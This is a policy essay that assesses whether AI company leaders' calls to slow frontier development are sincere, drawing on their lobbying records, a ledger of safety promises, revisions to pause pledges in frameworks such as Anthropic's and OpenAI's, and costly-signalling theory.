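The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quoted Amodei in January as saying we are "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but Anthropic did not raise the possibility of a pause until June. On June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that they expected this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported their conclusion that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models.

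Four days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief researcher, published the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development if necessary.

The Future of Life Institute considered these two statements and Hassabis's remark in January that he would back a pause if every competitor joined, and found that all three depended on heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

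Employees went a little further in July. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 signatories from frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not say anyone should use it yet. In August, OpenAI said it was already slowing its most advanced work to improve safety, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development to shore up* (2026).

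Amodei's September essay was the first call from a chief executive to propose an order of steps. His plan has three:

- Each company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs the other companies and, for some kinds of coordination, government support.
- The United States and its allies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

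Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks an extra year or two, much less than the many years Lifland asks for, could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead may be too short even for that.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders replied within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and promised nothing. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised embedded evaluators too, in the post that Wheatley (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In an interview released that day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis, whom Berkowitz describes as the chair of Google DeepMind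 and Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. So all four leaders appeared to agree, but only Amodei and Altman committed their companies to anything.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

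### Sincere concern, hype or regulatory capture

Critics have mostly offered two other explanations for these calls. One is hype, since warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and so worth paying for. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape rules to serve their own interests.

The timing is the best evidence for hype. Anthropic made its June call while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. OpenAI published its plan on the same day it announced that it had confidentially filed for its own share offering, according to *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, tied Anthropic's proposal to its share offering and said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take",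 according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*.

But these companies are almost always raising money or about to, so nearly anything they say will look well timed. If the warnings were hype, they should also have pleased investors. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets fell on the Monday after the September calls. The fall was only a dip, and Anthropic sold its shares without difficulty two months later, so the warnings probably didn't help or hurt the company much.

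David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In June he said that the company had compared AI to nuclear weapons, raced ahead anyway and now wanted the government "to save us from... you". Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley also argue that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

Whether a limit on AI progress would favor the leading companies depends on how it works. If every company may improve its models only at a certain rate, the company in front stays in front. If the rule applies only to models above a capability threshold, the leaders have to wait there while their competitors catch up. Amodei's September essay proposes limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", which sounds closer to the first kind, though that depends largely on what counts as unchecked. A reader who suspects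 capture can check where a draft law sets its threshold and which companies are just below it.

A less discussed explanation is that the companies hope to avoid harsher restrictions. Berkowitz notes that the September calls came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were looking for ways to act against AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. The analysts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. This motive explains the timing at least as well as hype does, and a leader who really fears AI could also have it.

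Alexander thinks all the cynical stories are clearly false. His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, mostly academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the field's highest prize for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is not quite right, because Hinton worked at Google until he left to speak about the risks, but giving up a well-paid job to do so hardly suggests that he wanted to promote Google's products.

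This argument shows that a well-informed person can honestly fear AI, but not that any particular chief executive does, because an insincere leader could repeat a true warning.

Alexander's evidence about what the leaders used to say is more relevant. Besides the 2013 debate, he quotes a July 2017 interview with Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, on the podcast *80,000 Hours*. Amodei feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he asked about organisations that might join later, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. The September 2026 plan is recognisably the same idea. Amodei had no company of his own in 2017, so he can't have invented the idea to protect Anthropic's lead.

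I think that settles, or nearly settles, whether Amodei's fear is real, but it doesn't show that his judgement is sound. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still be too quick to conclude that the safest course is for their own company to build it, especially once that conclusion has made them rich. The 2013 and 2017 records can't rule this out, because they date from before he had that incentive.

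The technology investor Gavin Baker makes a similar point from the other side. Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term", and added that he didn't want a few people in control of intelligence. If Baker is right, asking whether Amodei means it is the wrong way to judge the proposals. A rule that happens to help Anthropic could still protect the public, just as a rule that Amodei sincerely supports could still shut out competitors. (Investors such as Baker and Gurley may also have money riding on the outcome, so their motives deserve the same scrutiny.)

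Sacks proposed a practical test on September 12. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run was a small step of the kind he asked for.

### Positions on actual laws

When a company lobbies, it has to take a position on a specific text, and it often opposes something its chief executive seems to favour in general. The table shows what the five largest American developers did about four state bills and federal pre-emption, which would stop states from passing their own AI laws. Anthropic's position on the RAISE Act comes from Amodei, and the rest comes from the Future of Life Institute's record.

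| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Federal pre-emption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, helped to change it, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Supported, by its own account | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position, but urged California to align with federal rules | None recorded | Endorsed | Supported |
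| Google | Opposed | Industry group opposed | Industry groups opposed | Industry group opposed | Called for federal leadership and warned against state rules |
| Meta | Opposed | None recorded | Opposed through industry groups | Industry group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported it | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

These positions are more informative once we ask which companies each rule would burden. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required safety assessments and imposed other duties on every company in the table, so supporting it meant accepting a fairly heavy burden. Musk deserves some credit for backing it, although it would have slowed OpenAI as well as xAI. Anthropic's record on the bill is harder to interpret, because it supported the bill only after winning changes. In June Amodei explained that early rules might have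 created pointless work and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic preferred to begin with transparency. That argument is reasonable, but it would also appeal to a company that simply wanted lighter rules.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. All five companies now publish safety frameworks, so disclosure is a fairly small burden, and Anthropic gave up little by endorsing a law that requires much of what it already did. Opposition to a rule with such a small burden is more informative than support for it. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, objected that SB 53 was too broad and could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Some disclosures could do that, and the natural remedy would be to propose exempting them.

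SB 315 is more demanding because it requires independent audits, which would take companies' money and staff time and could embarrass them if the auditors found problems. OpenAI's endorsement therefore counts for more than support for a disclosure law would, though reviewers on the institute's panel criticised the company for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. They also said OpenAI had opposed SB 53, while the institute's own record lists no public stance. An outsider faced with such a disagreement should read the company's letter to California's governor, in which OpenAI wrote that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

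Federal pre-emption saves the companies money and leaves the public with most of the downside, because people in a state that wanted stronger protection would lose it unless Congress passed a law at least as strong. There is a decent argument for a single national standard, and Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that it would prefer federal rules. But in 2025 Anthropic wanted states to keep their powers in the meantime, while OpenAI and Meta wanted Congress to override them. A leader who sincerely wants national rules should be able to name a federal bill that imposes real duties and that the company is working to pass.

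Anthropic published its own federal proposal in June. It would require outside testers to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and it would let the government block releases that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. This was a considerable thing to offer, since Anthropic's own models would be among the first to face such a block and the government had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. But a company with established testing teams can meet such requirements more easily than one just reaching the threshold.

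Anthropic could also gain from limits on Chinese models. Olson points out that China probably wouldn't join a voluntary slowdown, so attempts to control AI could lead to limits on the Chinese open models that many American businesses use to save money. Those businesses would then pay more, some of it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Political spending

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Future of Life Institute reports that it has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026 on candidates of both parties who favour a national framework for AI. The group campaigns against what it calls "burdensome regulation", which includes safety testing before release and liability for harm.

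This is hard to reconcile with Altman's support for outside evaluators, and with the policy agenda in which OpenAI (2026) named resilience to new risks as one of its five principles. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, replies that the company does not directly fund any super PAC. The distinction is relevant because executives may spend their own money as they like, and Altman can hardly forbid it. But Brockman's spending still shows what at least one of the company's senior leaders wants in the law.

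Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports limits on AI and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Leading the Future has raised over six times as much, though from several donors. Anthropic's donation is stronger evidence of concern about safety than an essay because the company can't get the money back, but we would also expect it from a company that thought regulation would help it against rivals. The candidates' positions would help distinguish the two motives. If the money goes to candidates who want audits and the power to block releases, including Anthropic's, then Anthropic is supporting rules that would constrain itself as well as its competitors.

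The institute's panel found that what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public did not match how their companies did business and approached legislation. It criticized Google DeepMind and xAI most sharply, Google DeepMind because Hassabis speaks often about risk while Google is "largely uncooperative on policy", and xAI because it says little on policy apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047. The panel did not include Anthropic in this group, but according to the institute's file, Amodei's warnings grew sharper as the company weakened its promises to act alone.

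The panelists disliked opposition to safety bills, so their grades partly reflect their own view of which bills are good. Their evidence also ends on June 3, before any of this summer's calls for a slowdown. Hassabis may have had little say in Google's lobbying up to then. But he has now publicly endorsed Amodei's direction, and if Google agrees with him, the industry groups it belongs to should stop opposing bills like SB 315.

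## Check safety promises against what was done

Lobbying shows which rules a company's leaders want. Leaders also promise safety measures that no rule requires, and an outsider can often check later whether they kept those promises. The simplest method is to keep a list with one line for each promise.

### How to keep the ledger

Each entry needs the exact words of the promise, its date, its deadline, what an outsider could observe, what happened and how the company explains it. Before anyone knows the outcome, it helps to write down what would count as keeping the promise, because afterwards people are tempted to read the words to suit their opinion of the company. Saving a copy of the page also helps, because companies edit their websites.

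Five verdicts cover most cases:

- Kept: the company did what it promised by the deadline.
- Late: it did so after the deadline, or after the point at which the information would have been most useful.
- Broken: it did the opposite, or the deadline passed and it still hasn't acted.
- Unverifiable: outsiders can't tell.
- Rewritten: the company changed the wording before anyone could test the original.

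Some promises are not yet due. For example, Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

| Promise | Made, and due | What outsiders can observe | Outcome | Company's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for aligning superintelligence | July 2023, over four years | Very little, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | The 20% is for safety work across the company | Rewritten, and unverifiable in both versions |
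| Google: "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | July 2023, no deadline | Publication dates | The safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks after the model | The first release was experimental | Late |
| xAI: publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | May 2024, by February 2025 | Publication date and contents | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | None in public at the time | Late |
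| Meta: the same promise as xAI | May 2024, by February 2025 | Publication date and contents | Published a week before the deadline | None needed | Kept |
| Anthropic: a report on sabotage risk for each model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025, with each such model | Whether the report appears | Published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | None needed | Kept for that model |
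| OpenAI: "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards | April 2025, on reaching the threshold | Only the pauses that OpenAI announces | Paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 | It is strengthening its safeguards | Unverifiable |

OpenAI's 20% promise shows why the exact words are important. In July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which is a small amount by today's standards. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team the promise was made for, that the team had never come close to receiving its share. That August, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". His version may involve more computing power, but it is much looser, because "safety efforts" can include filters that OpenAI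 would have to build anyway to sell its products. The original promise covered four years, until July 2027, so it is not strictly broken, although the team no longer exists.

The Google case depends on what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests, on April 16. Google said the March version was experimental. But the public was already using that version, and the model card was meant to inform them. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers had examined the model.

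xAI and Meta made their promise at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. xAI's February draft applied only to future models, and the company said it would finish the document within three months, then took six. Mistral signed the same promise, but METR's list of twelve published frameworks in December 2025 did not include one from Mistral.

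A missed deadline should count in proportion to the harm the delay could do. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of its lapses, including a round of safety tests in 2024 that it finished three days after a three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed tests. The three days made no practical difference, and admitting the lapse is a good sign. Doubling the limit matters more, because it allowed a model to improve for twice as long between tests.

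When a company says it kept a promise, readers may have to take its word for it. In February, Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 it would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on October 6. Anthropic had said in advance that it would measure success by comparing its own findings with those of the bounty hunters. That is better than choosing a test afterwards, but Anthropic also graded the result.

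Turning the ledger into a percentage of promises kept would be a mistake, because a company could raise its score by making dozens of easy promises. Publishing a framework, as Meta did on time, takes some staff hours, while keeping a promise to stop training a valuable model could cost billions. Companies have changed these expensive promises the most.

### How the pause pledges changed

A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. In Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Each company then had to put this broad pledge into practice in its own framework.

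In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The changes differ a good deal, so their wording is worth comparing.

Anthropic made the clearest pledge and has retreated furthest from it. In 2023 it wrote, in a line later quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it fell behind on safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before Anthropic rewrote it, was more detailed. One of its thresholds was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, and another was a doubling of the pace of AI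 progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so doubling the pace would mean growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide at once, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not available, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also promised not to train anything equally capable until its security was good enough. A footnote made an exception if another company passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

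In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do whatever other companies did from what it recommended for the whole industry. For AI that doubles the pace of progress, it recommended security strong enough to protect the weights from well-resourced attackers, and a strong argument that users, employees and the AI itself would not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan was to run ambitious security projects, log and monitor all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish what it found. The company said it would also try to meet the industry recommendations, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

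Anthropic still promises to delay a model of this kind in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

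Although Anthropic gave up a rule about its conduct, other parts of the policy became stricter about how it must explain itself. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that receives its safety reports, must explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic removes important information from the public report on its most capable models, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version and may publish their criticism.

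Within nine months, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for a doubled pace of progress. It told investors this on November 10 in an amended prospectus, as Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based the claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. METR had reviewed the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

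Anthropic had also redefined the threshold during the year, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so we can't be sure that it would have met the 2025 version. If it had, the old policy would have required Anthropic to have at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, and to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The new policy requires neither before work can continue. No published pledge required the six-week training delay later that month, which Anthropic's leaders decided on at the time.

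OpenAI's pledge has changed less than some coverage suggests. Its 2023 framework scored models after taking safeguards into account, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if they lowered its score to "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones if it took steps to reduce the danger. The more important changes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) were that it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and added an exception for competitors.

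OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capabilities could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capabilities could create a new kind of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. At that point, OpenAI promised to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that meet a critical standard. If the promise is read literally, OpenAI could end the halt by specifying those safeguards and controls on paper, although it separately requires safeguards to be working while it develops such a model.

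OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It first has to confirm what the rival did and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's current ones because they leave a minimum standard in place during a race.

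OpenAI had to apply the critical threshold this summer. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would require.

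OpenAI may have kept its promise. It announced the problem quickly, paused a large run and set out safeguards. But it had promised to halt development, and outsiders don't know whether other work on Astra continued between August 7 and September 1. They also don't know whether the promise required OpenAI to stop before it was certain about the threshold.

Google DeepMind changed fewer words. Its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", are the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take extra steps such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold, which leaves it free to continue without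 breaking its word. It also said then that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions do less good if the rest of the field takes none.

Meta's 2025 framework promised a firmer action but set a higher threshold for it. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if it judged that a model had reached the critical level and it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophe scenarios. A model that gives attackers no more help than a rival's existing model doesn't uniquely enable anything, so the threshold depended on competitors' models from the start. Meta published a successor in 2026, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the institute's reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had retreated. To check that verdict, readers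 can look in the new document for a definite action at the highest risk level and for who decides that a risk can't be reduced.

All of these companies can change their frameworks by themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. METR found a provision for updates in all twelve frameworks it examined, and OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document". Such provisions are sensible in a field that changes monthly, but they also mean that the people a pledge is supposed to restrain can usually start the process of removing it.

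### Should a pledge depend on what rivals do?

A conditional pledge applies only if something else holds, such as competitors making the same sacrifice. Anthropic argues for moving towards conditional pledges on the grounds that the world's safety depends on every developer. It says that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to study the strongest models.

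An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it leads, and a careless rival has a 30% chance. The careful company is ahead and has an 80% chance of staying there, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. Suppose also that a six-month pause would halve the careful company's risk to 5% but give the rival time to catch up. If the rival's chance of taking the lead rises from 20% to 30%, the overall risk falls to 12.5%, so the pause is worthwhile. If the rival's chance rises to 50%, the overall risk increases to 17.5%. The break-even point is a 36% chance of the rival taking the lead.

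So a lone pause can help or harm, depending on the size of the lead, how careless the rival is and how much safety the pause buys. That is an argument against promising a long pause in every circumstance. It is a much weaker argument against a short one, particularly for a company with a lead of several months. (The example also assumes that only the leading company can cause a disaster, and that nobody else pauses in response. If either assumption is wrong, a lone pause looks better.)

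The other argument in favour is that an unconditional pledge misleads the public if a company's leaders know they would not stop while a rival raced ahead. Legislators may also put off passing laws because they expect the company to restrain itself. It is better for them to learn in February 2026 that Anthropic won't promise to pause alone than during an emergency.

This defends the new policy at the expense of the old one. Anthropic kept some form of the pledge for 29 months, during which people took jobs there and recommended its policy to other companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the pledge as a commitment to pause, although Anthropic always kept the right to amend it. Either its leaders promised something they would not have done, or they meant it and later changed their minds. Changing their minds is more forgivable, but it should still make an outsider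 cautious about relying on the company's next pledge for much longer than two years.

The main argument against conditional pledges is that a company in a race nearly always has an excuse not to delay. Anthropic still promises to delay only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that everyone who is close is being careful. Most of the time, several companies will be close together and at least one of them will be careless or secretive, so neither condition will be met. The second is particularly hard to meet because it applies to all close competitors. If there are five, and each independently has a 70% chance of being careful enough and able to show it, the chance that all five are is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

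Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will then use its best judgement. A company that wants to continue can therefore usually find an honest reason to do so. This also lets the least careful competitor release everyone else from their promises.

Companies could write conditional pledges that avoid much of this. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety practices, argues that when a step would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, the company should promise to take it if all the others do, and explain how it could verify that they had. Present pledges mostly lack that explanation. A company could promise, for example, to stop training above a certain amount of computing power within 30 days of independent inspectors confirming that four named competitors had stopped. Anyone could then see whether the condition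 had been met, and the company would have a reason to help the inspectors get access.

A company could also combine the two kinds of pledge by promising a short delay whatever its rivals do, perhaps 60 days after crossing a threshold, and making a longer delay conditional. The earlier estimate of Anthropic's finances suggested that it could survive a two-month delay, so a pledge of that length would be believable. On balance, the case for conditions on a long pause is good, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's new policy has no fixed minimum delay.

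### When a rewrite counts against a leader

Companies should change their safety policies when they learn something, so a rewrite isn't automatically a broken promise. Many of Anthropic's changes are harmless or helpful. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of its policy between April and July this year. One clarified that a doubled pace of progress meant faster progress in AI capabilities, not twice as much work from each researcher. Another gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers.

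Weakening a safety requirement looks worse when the company is about to have to meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said the dangers from such a model did not warrant protection against those insiders. It may be right about the security risk, but it could have made this argument at any time after writing the standard, and it did so just before it would have had to meet the original requirement.

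A company has good reason to rewrite a policy when new evidence emerges, such as a test showing that a safeguard doesn't work, but not when it meets a difficulty it could have foreseen when it made the promise. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic's 2025 policy already included an exception in case a rival raced past a threshold. In February Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused and others moved forward, "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the general pledge before that happened, when it could have kept the pledge and used the exception if necessary.

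In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change, gave its reasons and left the old text online for comparison. A company that quietly ignored its pledge would deserve a much harsher judgement. Mowshowitz reports, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. The charge of broken commitments is fair for the pause pledge, but calling all such commitments worthless goes too far. Anthropic has kept several smaller promises since then, and outsiders can still rely on it to publish the reports it has said it will publish.

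The February rewrite should lower an outsider's confidence that Anthropic's leaders will keep a burdensome promise under competitive pressure, but leave confidence in their candour roughly unchanged. How to judge OpenAI's rewrite depends on what the company puts in the new framework. The 2025 framework deferred deciding on the safeguards for critical capabilities, so a new version that specifies them would carry out the original promise. A version that raises the critical threshold above Astra's capabilities, or allows development to continue without the safeguards, would count heavily against OpenAI's leaders, because they began the rewrite only when a model was about to trigger the old rule.

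Checking promises against actions can be unfair to companies that promise more. In METR's December 2025 comparison, xAI's framework had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development. Apart from the broad promise it made in Seoul, xAI therefore had no development pledge to weaken. A ledger of only broken and rewritten promises would make xAI look better than Anthropic on this point, so the ledger should also list each important promise that a company has never made.

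### What happened when the chemical industry made promises

Other industries have tried voluntary safety commitments, and researchers have measured the results. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which set out principles and management practices for health, safety and the environment. Every member had to sign up, but the programme had no explicit penalties for members that failed to follow it.

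Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 1,500 chemical firms and 3,600 of their plants between 1987 and 1996. American law required the plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They could then see which firms joined and whether members cleaned up faster than non-members.

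King and Lenox found that chemical firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. They found no evidence that joining made firms improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They attribute this to the lack of penalties, which meant a firm could join for the good reputation and leave the hard work to others.

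The study is observational, so it can't prove that the programme itself slowed anyone down. Members were larger and more visible than non-members, and may have differed in other ways that the data did not capture. The programme could also have pushed non-members to improve, which would make it look less effective than it was. But the finding is a good reason not to treat signing a commitment or publishing a safety framework as evidence of safer conduct. AI safety is also harder to check than pollution, because no public register records how close each company has come to a disaster.

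Large frontier developers can now be fined for breaking some of their safety promises. Since January, California's SB 53 has required them to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework that the law enforces may not be the company's best-known one. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own risk tiers and procedure for changes. A ledger should therefore note which document contains each promise and what the company would pay for breaking it.

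## Look for safety decisions that cost the company something

Unlike most promises, some safety decisions immediately lose a company money, customers or part of its lead. Amodei says Anthropic has made such decisions many times. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. To decide between these views, an outsider has to look at each decision separately.

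### Why a costly act is better evidence than a statement

The economist Michael Spence explained the reasoning in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer wants able workers, but every applicant claims to be able. Suppose an able worker produces 2 units of value and a less able one produces 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of schooling, *y*, and 1 to everyone else. That schooling costs a less able person *y*, but it costs an able person, who finds it easier, only *y*/2.

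Qualifying raises anyone's pay by 1, so less able people don't enrol if the required amount of schooling, *y*, is more than 1, while able people enrol as long as *y* is less than 2. If the employer requires 1.5, only able people qualify, even if the schooling teaches them nothing useful. If the employer requires 0.5, everyone enrols and the certificate doesn't show who is able.

So an act is good evidence when it costs an insincere person more than a sincere one, and a high price is not enough. Suppose two chief executives could each delay a model at a cost of $1 billion in sales. One of them cares enough about a possible accident that avoiding it is worth $600 million to her, so her real cost is $400 million. The other gives the accident no weight. If the delay would also earn $700 million worth of goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators, only the first will delay. If the goodwill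 is worth $1.2 billion, both will, and outsiders learn nothing about either. They therefore have to subtract whatever a company gains by looking responsible from what it gives up. (Most of the money also belongs to shareholders, so a billion-dollar sacrifice may cost the leader personally much less.)

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They used four kinds of costly signal, which Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, had distinguished by when the cost falls and whether later conduct can change it:

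- Tied hands: the leader pays only for breaking their word. A chief executive who publicly promises a delay risks a scandal if an employee reveals that training went ahead.
- Sunk costs: the leader pays at the start and can't get the money back, for example by scrapping a finished model.
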